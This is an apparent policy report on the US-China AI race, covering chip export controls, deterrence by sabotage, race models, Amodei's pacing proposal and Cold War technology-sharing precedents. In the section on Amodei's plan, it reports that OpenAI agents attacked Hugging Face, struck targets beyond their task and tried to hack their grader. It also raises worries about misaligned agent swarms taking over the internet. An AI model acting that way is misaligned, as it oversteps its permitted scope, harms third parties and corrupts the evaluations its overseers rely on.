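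The lower rows assume that today's trends continue for years, which they may not. Even so, the lead that Amodei compares to Marines facing swordsmen differs in kind from the current US lead.

### How recursive improvement could widen the lead

Suppose a rival develops AI exactly as the leader does, but four months later. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the leader's AI can complete tasks twice as long as the rival's. If AI then starts to speed up AI research, that length might begin to double every month. The leader would speed up first, and once both sides were moving at the faster rate, its AI could complete tasks 16 times as long as the rival's. Recursive improvement can therefore greatly widen a lead in ability even if the rival stays only four months behind.

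For the lag itself to grow, the rival has to progress more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. A shortage of chips could cause this. Once AI does the research, computing power may limit progress, because a company needs it both to run AI researchers and to carry out their experiments. The country with 16 times as much could do far more of both. Export controls could therefore slow the rival's research as well as keep its models smaller.

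How long the process would last depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient allows twice as much research. Each doubling in efficiency then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1, in which case the rival gradually catches up in ability. Researchers have not agreed on a value for *r*, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress even if *r* is above 1.

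There was little sign of a runaway lead by mid-2026. According to The Decoder, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months more recently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their own models speed up their research, so the followers benefit too. A runaway lead could still emerge later, because AI does only part of the research so far.

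### Whether the controls have slowed China

Chinese developers go to great trouble to use American chips, which suggests that the controls do withhold something valuable. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic study from November 2026, gives the best technical evidence that they use these chips. Training starts with random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. The researchers recovered these traces from published models and searched for the kind of chip that would have produced them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. The method also correctly identified the kind of chip for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

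The study shows which chips the companies used to start each model, and its conclusion that they trained on the same chips is a reasonable inference. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Some may have been smuggled, and others may have been rented legally from data centres abroad. Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. This helps explain the low limit in the November rule. The limit of 750 H200s is equivalent to fewer than 750 of the faster Blackwells, so a Chinese company that rented enough Blackwells for such a run would now exceed it.

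Early signs suggest that the new rule has had an effect. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The Indian Express reported in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". But this evidence covers only a few weeks, and companies that want the rule relaxed have reason to complain about it.

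Huang argued that controls would strengthen China's own chipmakers, and some evidence supports this. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published model. Yet the newest models it could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all had traces matching Nvidia's Hopper chips. Chinese substitutes are improving, but most leading developers still preferred American chips for training. China's plan for its own chip industry is older than the controls, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement they caused. If they did speed it up, the coalition has gained time now but will face a stronger competitor later.

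The controls do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but explains only part of its quality, and several Chinese companies deny relying on the practice. American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning and try to detect customers who copy them. Tom's Hardware expects these defences to widen the gap if they work. García-Herrero (2026) is more doubtful, arguing in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can restrict the supply of hardware but that software spreads too easily for a complete separation.

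Distillation also creates a conflict between two steps of the entente strategy. Every new customer for an American model gives rivals another possible way to copy it, so the coalition would have to restrict its best models to protect its lead. But it would also have to share them to win over other countries.

### What a lead of months allows

A six-month lead is long enough to be useful in cyberdefence. A coalition whose models find security holes that a rival's models miss has that time to repair its own systems. In the July tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of about 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the American advantage was already limited. The lead also gives American companies time to sign up foreign customers first. Developers could use part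 of it for safety testing, as Aschenbrenner proposes, though critics doubt that they would during a race.

A six-month lead is too short to produce the "robust military superiority" of step 3. Armies take years to design, test and buy most weapons, and even cheap drones need factories. By the time an army received weapons designed with this year's best model, China would probably have an equally good model. The advantage would then go to whichever side could manufacture faster, and China accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Brookings.

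A lead in computing power could last longer than a lead in model quality. If China matched the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still run about 16 times as many copies of it, provided that both countries used the same share of their chips for this. Export controls also protect a lead in chips better, because a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers but cannot copy chips that way. A coalition that wanted to stay ahead for years would therefore have more reason to track its lead in chips than its lead in model test scores.

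The United States currently leads in both models and chips, and other democracies share in that lead only as far as Washington allows. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including users in allied countries, until the government lifted the order.

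## How rivals respond, and the case for slowing down

The entente strategy depends on China accepting the bargain in step 5. China could instead race harder, try to wreck the coalition's projects while it still can, or offer to slow down if the United States does the same.

### Why superiority may provoke the other side

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and arm in turn. Both can end up poorer and less safe even if neither wants a war. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that it is severe in periods when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell whether a neighbour's weapons are meant for attack or defence.

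AI is hard to sort in this way. A model that finds security holes can help a country repair its own computers or break into another's, and the same chips can run drug research or weapons design. Amodei wants superiority in order to protect democracies, but China's leaders can't verify that, and his 2024 essay gives them reason to doubt it because it describes superiority as the stick that will make rivals stop competing. China's leaders also talk about foreign AI much as he talks about theirs. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political security and critical infrastructure, according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

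Under the bargain in step 5, China would also have to make itself weaker in return for a promise. Once China has stopped competing, nothing forces the coalition to keep its word, and both sides know this in advance. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference makes the terms more attractive but no easier to enforce.

China can already destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, so even a country with a better army can't easily force it to accept anything. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubted that nuclear deterrence would protect a country from a rival with powerful AI. Such AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A rival might also take control of a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there is never an obvious moment for a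 nuclear response. He allowed that deterrence may hold, but thought the stakes too high to count on it.

Amodei offers these reasons for democracies to fear falling behind, but a Chinese planner could read them as a list of what an American lead would do to China. If nuclear deterrence holds, military superiority can't compel China to accept the bargain. If AI would break nuclear deterrence, China has a strong reason to act before the coalition's AI is good enough to do so. The entente strategy has its best chance between these two cases, if the pressure on China is heavy enough to make the bargain attractive but builds slowly enough not to cause a panic. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

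### Sabotage as a deterrent

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect a rival to respond with sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

They argue that a state has a reason to stop a rival approaching superintelligence, whatever it believes about AI safety, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and endanger everyone if it lost control. The state also has the means, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. It could start by spying, then use cyberattacks to covertly disrupt a model's training, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each power knows that the others can do this, none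 can safely try to become the sole dominant power.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the great powers, and they want to make it more stable. They say governments should make clear which actions would bring which response, and put data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. They still want the United States to compete, by keeping advanced chips out of dangerous hands and making more of its own. But they oppose a secret government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because they expect it to provoke this kind of attack.

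The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect. A nuclear launch is a distinct event whose meaning everyone agrees on, but no clear line separates ordinary commercial AI development from a bid for dominance. Recursive improvement could speed up with no visible change outside the data centres. A government that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product, and one that waits for certainty may act too late. Sabotage also only delays a rival, which can restore a copy of its model elsewhere and retaliate. But an unreliable threat can still be dangerous. If Chinese leaders accept even a rough version of the case for sabotage, the coalition will face the greatest risk of attack just as its lead becomes decisive.

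### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Max Tegmark's complaint in *The Hopium Wars* is that the race to AGI doesn't work like this. He calls it a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. AGI that nobody controls would take power from every government, including the one whose companies built it.
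3. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too.
4. Both sides will then cut corners on safety to get ahead.

By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, only on its arriving before the means of controlling it. His evidence is partly that progress toward AGI has been faster than researchers expected, and progress on control slower. He also thinks that much of what companies call alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, only teaches language models not to say bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The first AGI would probably combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and programming tools, and research on controlling such combinations had hardly begun in 2024. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner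 also accept that there is a danger of losing control, but expect to avoid it.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each country would let its companies sell any tool that meets national safety standards, which would be stricter for more dangerous tools. Developers of AGI would have to prove its safety quantitatively, as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Until they could, AGI would stay off the market like an unapproved drug. Tegmark expects America and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, without a treaty, because uncontrolled AGI would overthrow the Chinese Communist Party as well as the American government. The two countries could then harmonise their standards and press others to follow, in what he calls a detente.

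On LessWrong, where Tegmark posted the essay, one reader wrote that racing can still be rational for the United States even if losing control is a serious risk. The choice depends on how likely AI is to take over and how likely China is to race if the United States stops, and the essay estimates neither. Another reader doubted that self-interest would be enough to keep countries from building AGI, because some leaders would risk uncontrolled AGI rather than accept a rival's certain victory, and a government could enforce strict standards on consumer products while its armed forces pursued AGI in secret. Tegmark's plan would then need either an international agreement that each side can verify or leaders on both sides who are convinced that AGI is uncontrollable, and persuading people of that was the original difficulty.

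Readers also objected to the definition of tool AI. If a tool is an AI that people can control, then allowing only tools assumes that regulators can tell which systems are controllable. This is easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but not for the general assistants that customers want. Tegmark answered that companies would bear the burden of proof, as they do in aviation and medicine. One reader argued that the plan's ban on AGI would erode as training became cheaper. He thought that within about ten years small private data centres and then home computers could do the training, and governments would have to monitor or confiscate them.

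In another exchange, a reader suggested that people like Amodei think permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than extinction. Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy, since both countries could stick with controllable tools and the existing nuclear standoff. That would depend on each country being able to trust the other to do the same.

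The premise about China is the least secure of the four. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, argues that China will probably come to see limits on AI as in its own interest, and that even readers who think the risk of extinction is small should not want an arms race. The first claim is a forecast about a government whose private deliberations few outsiders can observe. The premise about control, which seemed speculative to many people in 2024, has since gained some support from Amodei himself.

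### A model of cutting corners

Tegmark assumes that racers neglect safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had calculated how much they would neglect it under simple assumptions. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team *i* has a capability *c*<sub>i</sub>, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*<sub>i</sub> between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub> wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*<sub>i</sub> and otherwise causes a catastrophe for everyone.

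A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much the teams would hate to see each other win. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore hold back as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken (or complete safety, if Δ is larger than *e*).

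With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 50%. Halving the enmity instead, to 0.4, has the same effect. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to make the race safer by increasing the lead, and Tegmark wants to reduce the enmity. But the entente strategy may increase the lead in ways that also increase the enmity. If the two grow in proportion, the chance of catastrophe stays the same.

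Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger generally grows with the number of teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It grows, too, as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows its rival is just behind also knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Because this finding is about capabilities, it doesn't count against inspections that show each side how careful the other is being.

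In the model, teams cannot sign agreements, sabotage competitors or change their minds halfway, and every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The last assumption may be the most misleading, since a government that thinks AI is easy to control would see no danger in racing.

### When a pact would be better than a race

A simple comparison, made up for illustration, adds the possibility of an agreement. As before, a safe victory for one's own side is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, *w* the chance of winning the race, and *v* the value of a rival's victory, which is the same as 1 − *e* in the model above. Then

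racing is worth (1 − *r*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*).

Now suppose the two sides sign a pact to slow down. Let *r*′ be the chance of catastrophe under the pact, *h* the chance that the pact holds, and *m* the value of a pact that holds. If it fails, the rival has cheated and wins. Then

the pact is worth (1 − *r*′)(*hm* + (1 − *h*)*v*).

Suppose *r* = 0.2, *r*′ = 0.1, *w* = 0.7, *v* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9. Here *m* is a little below 1 because each side gives up the hope of dominance. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this loss is worth accepting because the risk of being dominated also falls sharply and both sides can still have growth and medical progress. With these numbers, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608 and the pact is worth 0.18 + 0.63*h*, so the pact is better only if *h* exceeds about 0.68. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 0.3 rather than 0.2, the threshold falls to about 0.56.

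| Change to the starting numbers | The pact is better if its chance of holding exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Racing is more dangerous (*r* = 0.3) | 0.56 |
| Racing is far more dangerous (*r* = 0.5) | 0.32 |
| The pact does nothing for safety (*r*′ = 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Winning the race is very likely (*w* = 0.9) | 0.88 |
| Winning the race is a coin toss (*w* = 0.5) | 0.48 |
| A rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe (*v* = 0) | 0.69 |
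| A rival's victory is half as good as one's own (*v* = 0.5) | 0.64 |

How bad a rival's victory would be hardly affects whether racing or a pact is better, although public argument about the race is largely about that. A worse rival increases the harm from both a lost race and a broken pact. The chance of winning and the danger of racing matter much more. If the danger is above about 0.76, which is roughly the world Tegmark describes, the pact is better even if it is certain to fail.

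The comparison understates the case for the pact in one respect, because it assumes that a coalition whose partner cheats is certain to lose. If the coalition would instead notice the cheating and still win 40% of the time, in a race as dangerous as the original one, the threshold drops from 0.68 to about 0.49. Early detection therefore matters a lot. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, and each could check the other by satellite because launch sites are large and fixed. Satellites can also detect large data centres, but not what the chips inside are computing.

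### Amodei's plan to slow down

For years Amodei thought that calls for a slowdown made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

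He also thinks the extra time would now be useful. Trying to make AI safe in 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, he writes, whereas today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He would slow the growth of capabilities without halting the training of new models. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

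1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
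3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also says that the companies could pace development without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he again wants Washington to protect that lead by denying China chips and stopping smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists protecting models from theft and unauthorised distillation.

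Amodei described this strategy of using part of a lead for safety in January, but a country whose rival doesn't slow down can't delay its own progress by more than its lead without falling behind. If American companies halve their pace while China, six months behind, continues at full speed, China catches up after a year, and by then the slowdown has delayed the American frontier by only six months. The current American lead in models is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

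The case for slowing down is stronger if China slows down as well, which could happen without an agreement. Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods, so a slower frontier would give them less to copy, and the chip controls could slow them further. Amodei is relying on both effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that there is less cause for worry, because the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China when the post was published in late 2025. The blog equates that with a lead of one to two years, though the measured gap between models has turned out smaller. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

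Several critics think there is a deeper conflict between the two aims. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Amodei warns that AI may escape human control and also treats a lead in it as a source of national power. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei could answer that a country with a comfortable lead has time to make sure it keeps control, and the race model supports him on that point. It supports him less on diplomacy, since he is asking China to accept limits and inspections as part of a programme to deny it the means of catching up.

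Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that when Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices, it also induces them to race towards superintelligence. Others question the credibility of Anthropic and Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

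Amodei's competitors were friendlier. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead hold new abilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would do little about Amodei's main worry, which is AI that speeds up research inside the companies before the public sees anything.

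In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive improvement. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also restates the third step more bluntly, as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

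### How Beijing and Washington answered

The Chinese government objected to the part of the September essay about China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, The Korea Times reported. Neither Guo nor the newspaper rejected slowing down itself, but their replies don't show that China would accept limits, because Chinese diplomats routinely call for cooperation on AI governance and doing so doesn't commit China to anything.

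President Trump rejected the slowdown itself. He called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Alberto quotes this remark along with Altman's indirect reply that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. In terms of the comparison above, Trump spoke as though *w* were high and *r* were low. Amodei agrees with him that winning is important but disagrees about the danger.

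Trump was nevertheless prepared to talk to China about accidents. He and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at the time that one aim was to keep the most dangerous models away from non-state groups. The only earlier notable agreement came in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

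At their next summit, in late September, China and the United States agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of talks in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.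 The channel could remove one cause of the security dilemma by stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't affect the larger cause, each side's fear of what the other could do on purpose.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most that US-Chinese relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is a problem for the entente strategy, which expects a lead to make a rival more willing to bargain. A lead of a few months may have the opposite effect, and a much larger one might provoke the reactions that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two sides keep chip disputes out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere, whereas Amodei's plan puts safety and chips in the same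 programme.

The latest detailed account of the dialogue comes from Bessent. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted him as saying that the dialogue was established and that the two countries were setting up the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In early December it was still unclear whether the round of talks planned for November had taken place. Neither the September agreement nor Bessent's account includes a limit on how fast either country develops AI, so there is not yet a pact on pace whose chance of holding anyone could estimate.

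## Cold War precedents for offering technology in return for alignment

In step 4 of the entente strategy, the coalition offers other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. This can begin without China's agreement. Amodei calls the exchange "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace but doesn't develop the comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union both made such offers during the Cold War, but few won lasting loyalty.

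### What Eisenhower offered

Atoms for Peace came after a policy of denial had failed. From 1946 American law kept nearly all nuclear knowledge secret, and Washington tried to buy up the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. According to Peter Lavoy's history for the Arms Control Association, *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (2003), American officials then feared that Moscow would soon be able to offer reactors to other countries, and would win a propaganda victory in the developing world if the United States had nothing to offer.

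In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations on 8 December that the American nuclear monopoly had ended years before. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, each give some of their uranium and fissile material (which fuels reactors and bombs) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this store and distribute it for medicine, farming and, above all, electricity in "power-starved" regions. Weapons stockpiles would shrink as the store grew. He thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could start without worldwide inspection, over which earlier talks with Moscow had broken down.

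Unlike Amodei, Eisenhower invited the rival to join as a founder and asked nobody to support American foreign policy. His country's lead was also shrinking when he made his offer, whereas Amodei's coalition would be growing stronger. Both men, however, combine an offer of benefits with military strength. The American stockpile grew from 1,005 nuclear weapons to more than 20,000 during Eisenhower's eight years in office.

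The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission (1957) reported that the Soviet Union ignored the disarmament half of the proposal. The United States went ahead mainly through agreements with individual countries. Each recipient promised not to make weapons with what it received, to keep accounts of its material and, in time, to accept international safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. It would normally return used fuel to American plants, because used fuel contains plutonium, which can go into bombs. In exchange it got training, declassified research, enriched uranium and half the cost of a small research reactor, up to $350,000.

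### Who took it up

By mid-1959 the United States had 43 agreements in force with 41 countries and West Berlin, according to a progress report that James Lay, executive secretary of the US National Security Council, circulated that year with his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Seventeen American research reactors were running abroad and 16 more were being built. More than 1,800 foreigners had trained in Atomic Energy Commission courses and programmes. The 19 reactor grants cost only $6.65 million in total.

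The recipients included Franco's Spain, Salazar's Portugal and Trujillo's Dominican Republic, so promoting democracy was clearly not a condition. Washington also did not always trust its friends. *The nuclear nation and the German question*, a historical study of an American plan for a reactor in West Berlin, finds that Washington tried to keep tight control of West German nuclear work, which contradicted its claim that reactors served only peace.

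In 1959, India, Egypt, Yugoslavia, Indonesia and Ghana, whose leaders would found the Non-Aligned Movement two years later, had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Egypt and Yugoslavia got research reactors, or help building them, from the Soviet Union. India got fuel from Britain, a reactor from Canada and materials from the United States, and led the opposition to safeguards at the new International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had already noted that India was reluctant to depend on the United States and seemed determined to avoid safeguards.

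The agreements therefore went mostly to governments that were already friendly, and it is hard to show that they changed any country's alignment. They also didn't keep a country aligned when its government changed. Iraq signed in 1957, and army officers overthrew its monarchy the next year. By 1959, according to the report that Lay circulated, Iraq was hoping for a free reactor from Moscow.

The agency Eisenhower had proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United Nations approved its creation unanimously in October 1956, and it began work the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. Its fuel bank remained small. The United States offered about 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Henry Sokolski, a critic of the programme, writes in Persuasion that the two superpowers never made joint contributions.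 That is a fair judgment of the original plan, which was to shrink both arsenals. The political scientist Robert Strong describes the IAEA as becoming, in practice, an inspection agency for other countries' nuclear deals.

The inspection system and regulated nuclear trade have lasted. In December 2024 the United States had 26 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 50 countries, including China, according to the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*.

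### From peaceful reactors to bombs

In February 1955 the AEC sold India ten tons of heavy water for Cirus, a research reactor that Canada was supplying. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on ordinary uranium. That September the physicist Isidor Rabi warned the State Department that without effective controls "even a country like India" would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called an insult to India's peaceful intentions. Washington refused, but its terms for the heavy water were looser. India extracted plutonium from Cirus fuel and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. By then India had received more than $93 million in American nuclear loans and grants.

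Lavoy concludes that Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Israel and Pakistan also diverted American help. American officials enforced their rules loosely, other suppliers were laxer, and the officials thought more about the benefits of exports than about why a recipient might want a bomb. But he also credits the programme with the safeguards and norms that helped to stop weapons efforts in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea, and he sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an outgrowth of it. Sokolski is harsher, but his list of countries that made bombs through "peaceful" projects includes Britain and Russia, which both had the bomb before Eisenhower proposed the programme.

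Atoms for Peace may have done more good than harm if Moscow would otherwise have supplied the same countries with fewer controls. A National Security memorandum about fifteen years later still held that the United States had "more to gain than lose" by joining in friendly countries' nuclear plans, according to a history by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. By the end, the United States had sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, and the Soviet Union had exported more than 11 tons, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

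Iran shows another danger, that a government hostile to the supplier may inherit the technology. Iran's agreement took effect in April 1959, and in 1967, when the shah was a close American ally, it started up a five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran. The United States had supplied both the reactor and its weapons-grade fuel. After the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power, the United States stopped supplying fuel, and Argentina later provided some. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, far above what power stations use, and said it needed the uranium to fuel the reactor. Iran's enrichment technology came largely through a Pakistani smuggling network, but the reactor gave the country a respectable reason to go on enriching.

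### The Marshall Plan and Stalin's refusal

The Marshall Plan was a far larger offer. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion, or roughly 5% of one year's American output. The same share today would be about $1.5 trillion. Recipients had to plan their recovery together, open trade with each other and stabilize their currencies. They also paid the value of the goods they received into local funds, and Washington had a say in how they spent the money.

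Historians disagree about how much Marshall Plan aid contributed to Western Europe's recovery. Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that recovery was already under way in 1947. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen, in *The Marshall Plan* (1991), also found the aid too small to have caused the boom through investment alone. They think it mattered because it strengthened politicians who favoured markets and balanced budgets.

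Seventeen countries took part in the Marshall Plan. Ten of them helped to found NATO, the American-led military alliance, in 1949, and three more had joined by 1955. Austria, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out. Sweden took American aid and was about as exposed to Soviet power as Norway, a founding member, yet it remained neutral, so neither aid nor fear of the Soviet Union was enough to make a country join.

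The Marshall Plan was formally open to the Soviet Union too. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, came to Paris in June 1947 with about a hundred advisers and walked out within a week. Scott Parrish studied Soviet documents for *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan* (1994), which pairs his report with one by Mikhail Narinsky. He thinks Stalin seriously considered taking part but changed his mind when he saw that a joint plan would expose Soviet finances and draw eastern Europe towards the West. Stalin then made Czechoslovakia withdraw its acceptance, and communists seized power there the following February.

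The Marshall Plan offer to the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for step 5 of the entente strategy, in which the rival accepts the bargain. Stalin understood that prosperity on American terms might weaken his control of eastern Europe, so he refused the offer and tightened that control. Many American planners had expected him to refuse, and some were relieved that he did.

### A kitchen in Moscow

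In July 1959 Vice President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev argued in front of a model American kitchen at an exhibition in Moscow. Nixon claimed that an American steelworker could afford a house with that kitchen. Khrushchev answered that Soviet houses would last longer and that his country would soon overtake America. About 2.7 million people visited the exhibition over six weeks.

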